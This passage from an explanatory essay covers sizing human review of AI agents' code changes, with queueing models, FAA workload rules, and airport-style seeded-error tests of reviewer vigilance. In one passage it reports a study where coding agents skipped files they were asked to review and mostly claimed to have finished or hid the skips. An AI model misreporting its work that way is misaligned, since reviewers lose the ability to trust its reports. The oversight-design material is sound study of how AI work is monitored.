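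Calls may also arrive together, for example when all three migrations depend on a server that fails. If such a failure occurs in 5% of ten-minute periods and each task's overall chance of needing a person stays at 20%, one reserved reviewer is insufficient 11% of the time, hardly more than when calls are independent. Two reviewers are insufficient 5.4% of the time, up from 0.8%. Because a second reviewer helps much less with shared failures, each task needs a default action that the agent can carry out without a person.

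### What the reserve costs

If the team of four keeps one person free for the full three hours, its limit drops from 25 reviews a day to 18, as it does when somebody is ill. The 30% of time left empty in the plan can't replace keeping someone in reserve, because all four reviewers may be busy when a call comes. Under the queueing model used earlier, they are all busy 43% of the time.

Scheduling the uninterruptible stretches requires much less review capacity. If the three migrations each need ten minutes, the team can run them one after another with one reviewer on call for half an hour. This takes about as much reviewer time as one ordinary review, and two migrations can never need the reviewer at once. Running all three together would take the same 30 minutes of reviewer time in total, but would need three reserved reviewers to give the same assurance.

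The person on call can do ordinary reviews between calls, but this recovers little time when calls are frequent. With three tasks running continuously for an hour, a single reserved reviewer gets a call in about three of the six ten-minute periods. If getting back into the interrupted review takes another five minutes each time, the calls use up about 45 minutes, leaving about 15, too little for one 20-minute review. With one task running, about 42 minutes remain, enough for two reviews.

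The size of the reserve should also depend on how much harm the safe default does. With three tasks running together, reserving one reviewer takes ten minutes of reviewer time and prevents an average of 0.488 missed calls, so it is worthwhile if preventing a missed call is worth more than about 20 minutes of that time. A second reviewer takes another ten minutes but prevents only 0.104 more missed calls, which raises the threshold to about 96 minutes. One reviewer may be enough if the default merely restores the old database and postpones the migration until tomorrow, but a second could easily be worthwhile if the default would cut off a negotiation that the team can't restart.

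## Planning when review difficulty is unknown

A flight plan shows where an aircraft will enter a sector, whether it will climb or descend there, and where it will leave, which makes much of the controller's work predictable before take-off. The comparison with air traffic also fails here, because reviews have no such plan and a reviewer often learns how hard a change is only by reviewing it. A ten-line change can take an hour to check if the rest of the program depends on what it alters, yet under a limit of 25 reviews a day it counts the same as a corrected spelling mistake.

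The team of four plans to use 504 of its 720 minutes a day, which is enough for 25 reviews at an average of 20 minutes each. The table shows how often 25 reviews would overrun under three mixes of review times, all with this average and with long reviews turning up at random.

| Mix of review times | Days that exceed the planned 504 minutes | Days that exceed all 720 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Every review takes 20 minutes | None | None |
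| Four in five take 10 minutes, one in five takes an hour | 38% | 2% |
| Nine in ten take 6 min 40 s, one in ten takes 2 h 20 min | 46% | 10% |

### How the FAA stopped relying on flight times

The FAA's 36-second rule had a similar fault. Because it relied on average flight times, a sector full of climbing aircraft could get the same trigger number as one where all aircraft flew level. The FAA's 2018 staff notice, *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters*, replaced the rule with a workload-based method from 28 February 2019. The agency explained that flight time doesn't reflect a sector's workload or traffic complexity and doesn't adjust when these change. The old rule also covered only single sectors, although controllers often work several in combination.

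Researchers had criticised the rule a decade earlier. Welch, Andrews and colleagues, in *Applications of a Macroscopic Model for En Route Sector Capacity*, pointed out that it sometimes allowed dangerously dense traffic in small sectors, because it left out the work of keeping aircraft apart. Its cap of 18 aircraft was also too low for many large sectors. They proposed adding up the share of the controllers' time that each kind of work takes. In simplified form, the total is

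$$G = G_b + \tau_t\,\frac{N}{T} + \tau_c\,k N^2$$

where $N$ is the number of aircraft in the sector, $T$ is the average time they take to cross it, and $G_b$ is the share of time that goes to background duties. Each crossing takes $\tau_t$ of the controllers' time and each potential conflict between two aircraft takes $\tau_c$. The constant $k$ depends on the size of the sector, the speeds at which aircraft approach each other and how far apart they must stay. The sector is full when $G$ reaches about 0.8. If the number of aircraft doubles, crossings take twice as much time but conflicts take four times as much. Reviews might behave similarly when many open changes touch the same code, since ten changes form 45 pairs that could clash and 20 changes form 190.

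The FAA developed its new method with the MITRE Corporation, which runs a federally funded aviation research centre. The notice doesn't give the calculation, but *Workload-Based Capacity for Air Traffic Management* describes a MITRE model that estimates a sector's capacity from the time controllers spend on tasks. The Transportation Research Board's *Task Load Model* (2010) reviews a similar MITRE model that the FAA used to plan staff numbers. In that model, simulated traffic triggers eight kinds of task, each with a time in seconds, and the model adds some time for watching the radar screen.

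Accepting an aircraft from another sector takes 17.4 seconds, for example, and handing it on takes 14.0. Clearing it to climb or descend takes 14.6, and keeping it apart from another aircraft takes 27.6. Excluding monitoring, a flight that crosses the sector at a constant altitude needs 31.4 seconds and one that climbs and comes close to another aircraft needs 73.6, but the old rule allotted 36 seconds to each.

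These task times have a weak basis. The Transportation Research Board's committee found in *Air Traffic Controller Staffing in the En Route Domain* that none of them came from observing controllers. MITRE had derived most of them by splitting each task into small actions, such as pressing a key or speaking a syllable, and adding up a standard time for each. In an FAA experiment run for another purpose, a syllable took about 25% longer than the model assumed. The committee also doubted that the times could simply be added, because controllers do some tasks at once and may change pace when they are busy. It still judged the model better than earlier ones because the model takes traffic complexity into account.

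Code review doesn't appear to have even an imperfect table like this. A controller's tasks follow set procedures, and flight data show when most of them will arise. A reviewer has no set procedure for working out what a change was meant to do or tracing its effects through unfamiliar code, and may not realise until halfway through that this work is needed. Review time also depends on how well the reviewer knows that part of the code, which no one can tell from the change itself.

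### Why variation lengthens the queue

When review times vary, people wait longer even if the average review time stays the same. The Pollaczek-Khinchine formula, named after two mathematicians who worked on queues in the 1930s, gives the average wait for a single reviewer:

$$W = \frac{u}{1-u} \times \frac{1+c^2}{2} \times L$$

Here $W$ is the average time a change waits before its review begins, $u$ is the reviewer's utilisation, and $L$ is the average review time. $c^2$ is the variance of review times (their average squared difference from $L$) divided by $L^2$. The formula assumes that changes arrive at random and that the reviewer takes them in order of arrival.

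If reviews average 20 minutes and utilisation is 70%, the waits for the three mixes in the table above are about 23 minutes when all reviews take the same time ($c^2 = 0$), 47 minutes when the variance equals the squared mean, and 117 minutes when the variance is four times the squared mean. The simpler waiting-time formula used earlier to set capacity matches the middle case.

The formula follows because a newly arrived change must wait for any review in progress and then for the changes already in the queue. The reviewer is busy a share $u$ of the time, and a review in progress has an average of $R$ minutes left, so the first part of the wait averages $uR$. By Little's law, the second averages $uW$. The average total wait is therefore $W = uR + uW$, which gives $W = uR/(1-u)$.

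Variation in review time matters only through its effect on $R$. If every review takes 20 minutes, the current review has ten minutes left, on average, when a new change arrives. In the third mix, the 140-minute reviews are only a tenth of all reviews but take up 70% of the reviewing time. A change that arrives while the reviewer is busy will therefore usually arrive during one of these long reviews, and the average time left on the current review is 50 minutes.

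The team would have to cut planned utilisation from 70% to about 48% to bring the wait in the third mix back to 47 minutes. If all reviews took the same time, it could plan for 82% utilisation with the same wait. When reviewers share a queue, a common approximation multiplies the wait by the same factor of $(1+c^2)/2$, so the seven-minute wait for four reviewers at 70% would become about 18 minutes in the third mix.

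Knowing which reviews will be long would shorten the average wait without any extra review time. If the reviewer in the third mix always took waiting short reviews before long ones, the average wait would fall from 117 minutes to 55. Short reviews would wait 44 minutes and long ones 148. This improvement depends on how well anyone can identify the long reviews in advance.

### Two studies that try to predict review effort

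In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) analysed 33,707 agent-written pull requests from 2,807 public repositories. They added up the reviews and comments on each one and labelled the fifth with the highest totals high-effort. They then trained a model to identify high-effort pull requests from information available when the agent opens them, such as their size, the types of file they touch and whether their descriptions include a plan.

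The model's AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pull request that takes a lot of effort to review than to a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model scored 0.96 when trained on older pull requests and tested on newer ones, many of which could come from repositories in the training data. On repositories outside the training data, its AUC fell to 0.83.

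A rule based only on the number of changed lines scored 0.93 in the test on newer pull requests but 0.65 on unfamiliar repositories. A team with its own records could get most of the benefit by sorting changes by size, but size bands copied from another project would probably be much less useful. Unfamiliar agents mattered less than unfamiliar repositories, since the AUC stayed above 0.95 when Dao and colleagues left each agent out of the training data in turn.

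A model can have a high AUC even when most of its warnings are wrong. Among changes of fewer than 51 lines, the model's AUC was also 0.96, but only 3.5% of the top-ranked fifth needed heavy review, because very few changes that small do. Some small changes looked safe and then stalled when the agent couldn't deal with a reviewer's subjective comments.

In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) used the same collection of pull requests, AIDev, but included ones that people had written. They tried to predict the actual number of review comments and the hours until a merge. Their predictions explained 20% of the variation in comments ($R^2$ = 0.20) and 12% of the variation in time to merge ($R^2$ = 0.12), where always predicting the average would explain 0%. On average, the predictions were off by one comment and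 24 hours.

| | Dao and colleagues | Pansuriya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | Written by agents | Written by agents or people |
| Target | Whether reviews plus comments are in the top fifth | Number of review comments; hours to merge |
| Test data | Newer pull requests, then unfamiliar repositories | Each of five parts of the data in turn |
| Measure | AUC | $R^2$ and average error |
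| Result | 0.96, then 0.83 | $R^2$ of 0.20 for comments and 0.12 for time to merge |

The results are compatible because ranking is easier than predicting an amount. Suppose five pull requests receive 0, 1, 1, 2 and 30 comments, and a model predicts 1, 1, 1, 2 and 5. The model ranks the pull request with 30 comments first, so its AUC for finding the top fifth is a perfect 1. Its $R^2$ is only about 0.07 because its prediction for that pull request is 25 comments too low.

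The tests also differed in difficulty. Pansuriya and colleagues don't report a separate test on unfamiliar repositories, so their results, already modest, could be worse on those. They attribute much of the unexplained variation to reviewers' availability and team habits, which no description of the code change would capture.

A ranking is enough to decide the order of reviews. In the second mix, one review in five takes an hour. If a model flagged a fifth of all changes for later review and every flag were right, the average wait would fall from 47 minutes to 29. Dao and colleagues report that flagging the top fifth caught 69% of the high-effort pull requests. At that rate, the average wait would be 34 minutes, so an imperfect ranking would still provide most of the benefit. But filling a day with 504 minutes of review requires an estimate of how long each review will take, and the second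 study suggests that such estimates will be poor for individual changes.

The 34-minute figure also depends on the assumption that the pull requests with the most comments take the longest to review. But a reviewer can spend 40 minutes reading a change and approve it without comment, or leave five comments in five minutes. Neither study measured how long reviewers spent reviewing, and time to merge is mostly waiting time.

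Counting comments also makes neglected work look easy. In the AIDev data, 28.3% of the agents' pull requests merged almost immediately, most of them from OpenAI's Codex. Some of these changes were probably trivial, but a merge within a minute leaves no time for a careful review. A model trained on such records partly predicts which changes people tend not to check. A team that used it to set review times would allow the least time for those changes.

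### Why equally accurate agents need different amounts of review

The number of reviews also depends on how well an agent can flag its own doubtful results. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. For each case, a system read a patient's record and answered a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It also stated its confidence as a percentage. Answers below a chosen confidence threshold went to a human reviewer, and the rest stood without review.

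If a share $s$ of answers stands without review, a share $a$ of those is correct, and human reviewers resolve a share $h$ of the others correctly, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

$$R = s\,a + (1-s)\,h$$

Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's threshold on half of the cases, then tested it on the other half against a reliability target of 76%. When choosing, they aimed five points above the target, because a threshold that barely meets the target on one set of cases often misses it on another. Across the range of targets they tried, 95% of the thresholds passed with this margin and 46% without it.

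Without help, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. Meeting the target required human review of 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. A team that could do 25 reviews a day could therefore accept about 64 cases a day from GPT-5.4 or 84 from Sonnet 5.

The difference comes mainly from the confidence figures. Sonnet 5's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5.4's did, with an AUC of 0.68 against 0.60. Based on the published reliability figures, about 84% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were correct, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and no threshold met the target without sending every case to a person.

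Coarse confidence values also make comparisons at a single target unreliable. Two other systems were equally accurate, but the one with the better confidence signal needed almost twice as much review because its nearest usable threshold was far above the target. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems across a range of targets.

Chatrath and colleagues had no people review these cases and instead assumed that human reviewers would get 90% of them right. Sonnet 5 would still have met the target if reviewers got only 68% right, but GPT-5.4 needed at least 81%. The researchers also counted cases rather than minutes, and they acknowledge that review effort can vary greatly between cases. A system that is better at picking out its doubtful answers may send people harder cases. If Sonnet 5's cases took 32% longer to review than GPT-5.4's, the two systems would need the same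 amount of reviewer time.

### Timing and grouping reviews

A team that can't forecast individual reviews can still learn how long different kinds of review take. When reviewers time their work, they should also record the kind of change. These kinds have to be defined by facts known before the review starts, such as the size of the change, whether it touches a database, and whether the agent has worked in that repository before.

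For each group, the team needs the mean review time and a high percentile. The 90th percentile is the time within which nine out of ten reviews finish. Only two or three of 25 timings lie above it, so estimating it reliably takes more data than estimating the mean. With around 100 timings, about ten would lie above it. Until then, the team could use the longest of its 25 timings as a cautious limit.

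The figures below are invented to show how a plan might work. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

| Kind of change | Reviews in the day | Mean | Standard deviation | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 12 | 8 min | 6 min | 15 min |
| Ordinary | 8 | 22 min | 18 min | 43 min |
| Difficult | 3 | 60 min | 45 min | 113 min |

If each review took its mean time, these 23 reviews would take 452 minutes, within the planned 504. But if the day's total roughly follows a bell curve, it will exceed about 574 minutes on one day in ten. The three difficult reviews account for two-thirds of the variance. If the team moves one of them to another day, the total will stay within about 500 minutes on nine days out of ten. Postponing two ordinary reviews instead would free 44 minutes on average but leave most of the uncertainty.

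The team shouldn't add up the 90th percentiles of the individual reviews. The total is 863 minutes, which is more than the team has, but it overstates the time needed because all 23 reviews are very unlikely to run long on the same day. A single review's 90th percentile is useful for scheduling work that has to wait for that review. If a database migration can start only after a difficult review, for example, the team should allow 113 minutes for the review rather than 60.

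### Stopping a review that runs long

The 90th percentile can also serve as a stopping point. When a routine review reaches 15 minutes, the reviewer stops and decides whether it belongs in another group. The review might then get a longer slot, go to someone who knows the code better, or return to the agent with instructions to split the change. When most reviews are short and a few are very long, a review that has run over will probably need much more time. In the third mix from the start of this section, any review unfinished after ten minutes takes another two hours and ten minutes.

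Reaching the limit must never count as approval. The reviewer should leave notes on what they have checked so that the next session can build on them. Even with notes, resuming a review takes extra time, so a review that is clearly two minutes from the end should continue.

The team should keep all the minutes spent on a reclassified change in the records of the change's original group. Otherwise, routine reviews will look quicker than they are, and the next plan will allow too little time. The team should also record why each review ran over. Under the FAA's *Monitor Alert Parameter* rules, staff must document the reasons for any change to a sector's baseline number. When the same sector triggers alerts at the same time every day, they must also analyse the cause, which can lead to a redesign of the sector. Similarly, if a review team keeps reclassifying routine changes to the same billing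 module, it should give that module its own group.

### Evidence that shortens a review

Agents can shorten reviews by doing some of the preparation. A team could require each change to come with a statement of what it should do, a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, and a list of affected files that the agent didn't examine. If this cut the average review from 20 minutes to 15, the daily limit would rise from 25 to 33. It might also bring some of the longest reviews down to an ordinary length, since reviewers probably spend much of that time working out what a change is for.

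A program outside the agent's control should run the tests and record which files the agent opened, so that reviewers don't have to rely on the agent's own account of its checks. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed to have finished the review or didn't disclose the skipped files.

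The evidence should also address the particular fault a change might cause. In another study that Wang and colleagues cite, 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that produced no error message. They had run general checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose such defects. For a change to invoice calculations, a passing test suite may be less useful than ten old invoices recalculated with the new code.

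Reading evidence takes time too, and agents can easily produce pages of it. A team can test whether evidence helps by requiring it for a random half of the changes in one group, reviewing all the changes to the same written standard, and timing the reviews. If evidence neither shortens reviews nor helps reviewers catch more faults, the team should ask for less of it.

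## Checking whether the limit protects review quality

A short queue is weak evidence that a limit is working, because reviewers can also clear a queue by reading less. Suppose 60 pull requests reach the team of four on a day when it has 504 minutes for review. If the reviewers spend 20 minutes on each pull request, they finish 25 and leave 35 waiting that evening. If they spend 8.4 minutes on each, they clear the queue.

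Suppose also that a tenth of the changes contain a fault, and that reviewers catch 85% of faults when they spend 20 minutes on a change but only 60% when they spend 8.4. Reviewers would then miss about 0.4 faults in the 25 longer reviews and 2.4 in the 60 shorter ones. These catch rates are invented, but something similar may have happened at the firm that He and colleagues studied, where merge times improved while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled.

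### Six indicators and their weaknesses

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, warns that oversight can be overloaded without anyone noticing, long before the overload causes a specific failure. It recommends tracking the six indicators below. The explanations in the other two columns are partly inference.

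| Indicator | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Queue age | Work is arriving faster than people review it | Hasty approvals shorten the queue, and work that skips people never enters it |
| Approvals per hour | A sudden rise may mean that reviewers are skimming | Easier work also raises it |
| Time spent per item | Reviews are too short for the size of the change | A page can be open on screen while nobody reads it |
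| Escalation rate (share of items passed to a person, or to someone more senior) | Agents are attempting riskier work, or a check has become stricter | Sending more to people can overload them, as in Turan's simulation |
| Override rate (share of agents' proposals that reviewers reject or change) | A fall may mean that reviewers have stopped disagreeing | Better agents produce the same fall |
| Seeded-error detection | How often reviewers catch faults that the team planted | Small samples, and planted faults that are too easy |

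Every indicator except seeded-error detection is ambiguous, because nobody knows how many faults the work contained. If 10% of changes are faulty and reviewers catch 80% of those, they override 8% of changes. The override rate would fall to 4% if the agents improved and only 5% of changes were faulty, but also if the agents stayed the same and reviewers caught only 40% of the faults. Seeded errors are faults that the team deliberately places in the review stream. The team knows how many there are, so a fall in detection is easier to interpret.

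Review time per item is more informative alongside the approval rate and the complexity of the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests two warning signs: review time that drops while the approval rate stays constant, and review time that doesn't rise as the agent's work gets more complex. A reviewer who spends eight minutes on a 50-line change and nine on a 500-line change probably isn't reading most of the longer one.

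But shorter reviews aren't always worse. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and their accuracy did not meaningfully change, so the time saved was a real gain. They also felt more confident, which the results didn't justify.

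Asking reviewers how sure they are is therefore a poor substitute for testing them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), the study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, participants were about equally confident on every task, even though the share of defects they found varied substantially. Counting reviewers' checks would not have revealed this variation either, because participants sometimes misread the evidence from their own checks.

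Queue age also covers only part of the time a fault stays in place. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring three intervals: from an agent's action to an automated flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to a fix. If the flag comes three days after the action and a reviewer responds within an hour, queue age looks excellent even though the fault was live for those three days.

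### How airports test baggage screeners

Airports have used seeded errors for decades. Software called threat image projection adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the X-rays of real bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was projected. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image. According to *Threat Image Projection*, an archived page from TSA, the American airport security agency, the results help evaluate individual officers and plan training.

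Projected threats also give screeners something to find. People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, and real bombs are very rare. Reviewers could likewise become more likely to miss faults as agents improve and faults become rarer, so seeded errors might help keep reviewers attentive as well as measure their performance.

The best evidence that the test works comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, and compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more projected threats also did better in the covert tests, so the projected images measured a relevant skill. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items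 on average, a smaller share than they caught of the projected ones. A review team should likewise expect its seeded-error score to be higher than its true catch rate, and use the score mainly to spot changes.

Some projected threats are easy to recognise as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had screeners rate a sample of 600 images. They judged 34% to have visible flaws or implausible scenes, such as a threat item placed openly in a tray. Screeners might learn to look for the flaws instead of the threats.

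### Running the test on agent work

The most realistic seeded errors are probably faults from real past changes, rebuilt in current code. A missing permission check that caused an incident last year is a better test than an obvious typo. Someone other than the reviewers inserts the fault into an ordinary-looking pull request, and the program that manages the queue prevents anyone from merging it. Reviewers know that the tests exist but not which changes contain them, and they get the result as soon as they decide.

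For approval requests, the team can change only the text the reviewer sees. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, approving a false prompt did not run anything dangerous.

The test should also include some correct changes, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every seeded error. Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms because the airport's system counted all other rejected bags together, and many of those broke rules on items such as liquids. A review team can give a second person plenty of time to check a few rejections.

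Seeded errors also belong in work that skips human review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes placing them across all agent activity and measuring the share that neither automated monitors nor people catch. Suppose people review 25 of a day's 60 changes and miss 15% of the faults, while the other 35 changes get only an automated check that misses 30%. Testing the reviewers alone would give a catch rate of 85%, but the whole process catches 76%.

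### How many seeded errors are enough

If reviewers catch 18 of 20 seeded errors, their measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be much lower. A standard way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of seeded errors, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The last column of the table assumes that one of the team's 25 daily reviews contains a seeded error, which uses 4% of the team's capacity.

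| Caught | 95% interval for the true rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% | 4 weeks |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% | 20 weeks |
| 360 of 400 | 87% to 93% | 80 weeks |

Twenty tests can still warn a team that reviewers are catching fewer errors. If the true catch rate is 90%, reviewers will miss five or more of 20 seeded errors in only about 4% of four-week periods. If it has dropped to 75%, they will miss that many in about 59% of periods. A team that investigates after five or more misses would have few false alarms and would probably notice a drop of that size within two periods.

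Twenty tests are far too few to judge individuals. Buser and colleagues calculated reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, required between 93 and 189 projected threats per screener, depending on the half-year. A reliability of 0.8, the minimum they recommend before a score has consequences for a screener, required between 159 and 324. If each of the four reviewers saw one seeded error every four working days, reaching even 159 would take about two and a half years.

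The number needed rose over time because most screeners were scoring close to the maximum, which made them hard to tell apart. They may have improved or come to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%. A review team should also retire old seeded errors, but if it replaces them all at once, it can't tell whether a lower score comes from worse reviewing or harder tests.

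The most useful comparison is between light and heavy days. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends having people judge past cases with ample time, then measuring how many known faults reviewers catch under normal load. Naito would plot errors against daily workload and set the limit conservatively below the point where errors start to rise. In airport screening, that point can come early. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of projected threats in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high. The European Union lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over longer periods.

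A small team can detect only large effects of load on review quality. If reviewers catch 90% of seeded errors on light days and 60% on heavy days, the team would need about 30 seeded errors on each kind of day, or 12 weeks of tests, to have a good chance of confirming the drop. Confirming a drop from 90% to 80% would take about 200 seeded errors on each kind of day.

### What to do when load exceeds capacity

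The order proposed below follows air traffic managers' practice of starting with the measures that disrupt the least work. Nobody appears to have tested it on agents.

1. Hold new low-priority tasks before they launch.
2. Slow the agents that are already running by spacing out their approval requests, except during stretches that can't safely pause.
3. Reroute low-risk reviews to an automated check, and other reviews to qualified people with time to spare.
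4. Add reviewers. A fifth person with three hours would raise the team's limit from 25 reviews to 31.
5. Stop all launches until the queue is back within the limit.

Suppose 40 pull requests are due today. Holding eight low-priority tasks leaves 32, slowing some running agents moves three more to tomorrow, and automated checks can handle two of the rest. With a fifth reviewer, the team has enough time for the remaining 27 reviews and doesn't need to stop launches.

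If the review workload keeps growing, adding reviewers once only delays the overload. Naito calculates that when the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity once delays the overload by 2.6 years.

The team should skip the earlier steps if a dangerous change has got through review or if reviewers' detection rate for seeded errors has fallen sharply. Stopping launches doesn't affect agents that are already running, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and roll back changes that haven't taken effect.

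If detection falls while the queue is within its limit, the limit is probably too high. The team could raise the planned time per review from 20 minutes to 25, which would lower the limit from 25 reviews to 20.

### Raising the limit, and who should set it

Before raising the limit, the team needs new timings showing that reviews which meet its written standard now take less time, perhaps because agents supply better evidence. It then needs to show that the detection rate doesn't fall at the higher limit. A short queue or an approaching deadline doesn't justify an increase.

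The team could try 28 reviews a day and keep the increase only if the lower end of the interval for seeded-error detection stays above 80%. Catching 90 of 100 seeded errors would meet that condition, but catching 18 of 20 would not, because the smaller sample gives a wider interval. At one seeded error a day, reaching 100 would take 20 weeks. Four a day would shorten the trial to five weeks but take up about a seventh of the reviews. The team should be quicker to lower the limit than to raise it, because missed faults may stay hidden for months, unlike delays, which everyone notices.

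People who want more output benefit from a high limit, so they shouldn't set it or choose the seeded errors. British aviation separates these roles. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* explains that the company, a defence and security contractor, creates the threat items and checks the quality of the resulting images for the aviation regulator and the transport ministry. The companies that build image libraries from those items don't make the final decision on whether the images are good enough.

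In a software company, someone from security or reliability could do this job, provided nobody judges them by the number of merged changes. Reviewers are biased toward a low limit because it makes their day easier. They should be able to lower the limit for a day if they are overloaded, but the permanent limit should come from published timings and test results that both sides can check.

### Whether throttling is worth its cost

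The main objection to the limit is that agents work cheaply and fast, so making them wait for people wastes most of their value. On this view, companies should improve automated checks until the checks can replace human review.

Anthropic's experiment strongly supports this argument in the case of approval requests. Testers refused only six dangerous commands that the automated check had missed, so adding the testers to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically checked ones. That comparison is weaker evidence, because users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes and a model graded the harm.

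These results show that approving prompts out of habit adds little to a good automated check, but they don't show how much a fresh reviewer with enough time would add. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. It also reports that business customers who use the automated check produce about 25% more pull requests, so removing approval prompts may create more work for whoever reviews the finished changes.

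For finished code, Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, accepts much of the objection. He argues that people can no longer read every line and should instead sample and audit automated reviews. He cites an engineer who ran four AI review tools on 146 pull requests and found that 93.4% of the 617 flagged locations were flagged by only one of the four tools. The tools evidently notice different things, so using several may help. But a flagged location isn't necessarily a fault, and the count leaves out anything all four missed.

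Osmani still wants people to review changes that could do serious damage, because models may share blind spots, rarely detect unwritten requirements, and can't be accountable for a failure. Naito adds that a lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer failures. If agents make half as many errors per change but produce four times as many changes, total errors double.

The low cost of agents' work also weakens the objection. An idle agent costs very little, and a team can often rerun a discarded task. What the team loses by waiting is the benefit of having the change sooner, which may be large or small. Waiting for a full review instead of accepting a hasty one today is worthwhile when

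$$q\,g\,c > d\,t$$

where $q$ is the chance that the change has a fault, $g$ is how much the full review raises the chance of catching it, $c$ is the cost of a missed fault, $d$ is the cost of each hour's delay, and $t$ is the number of hours.

Suppose a tenth of changes have a fault, a full review raises the catch rate from 60% to 85%, and a change would wait eight working hours for that review. If each hour of delay is as bad as losing three minutes of work, the whole wait is as bad as losing 24 minutes. The full review catches an extra fault in 2.5% of changes, so the wait is worthwhile if a missed fault would take more than 16 hours to fix. A billing error that takes 200 hours to fix justifies the wait, but a help page mistake that takes one hour doesn't. If the change closes a security hole and each hour of delay is as bad as losing two hours of work, the wait is as bad as losing 16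 hours. The review would save only five hours on average, even if a missed fault took 200 hours to fix, so the change should go to the front of the queue.

Relying on automated checks is easiest to justify when a program can verify the result, the team can easily undo the change, and few people depend on it. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a developer working alone who releases about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. Chen writes detailed plans before the agents start and built an automated check that runs before each merge. Limits also add little where the amount of work is stable and reviewers already keep up.

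The case for human review and a limit is strongest for the high-risk work described earlier, such as payments and irreversible actions, and for old systems that many people have to understand. Faults there can be expensive and may take months to appear. Naito would introduce limits only if the expected harm they prevent exceeds the losses from the delay. He doesn't claim that any field meets this condition, because nobody has estimated these two amounts.

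A team can use seeded errors to find out which side is right about its own work. It could run 100 of them through the automated check, then give those it misses to reviewers who have enough time. If the check misses 15 and reviewers catch only one of those, human review adds little for that kind of change, and the team can move its reviewers to other work. If reviewers catch ten, removing human review would triple the number of errors that get through.
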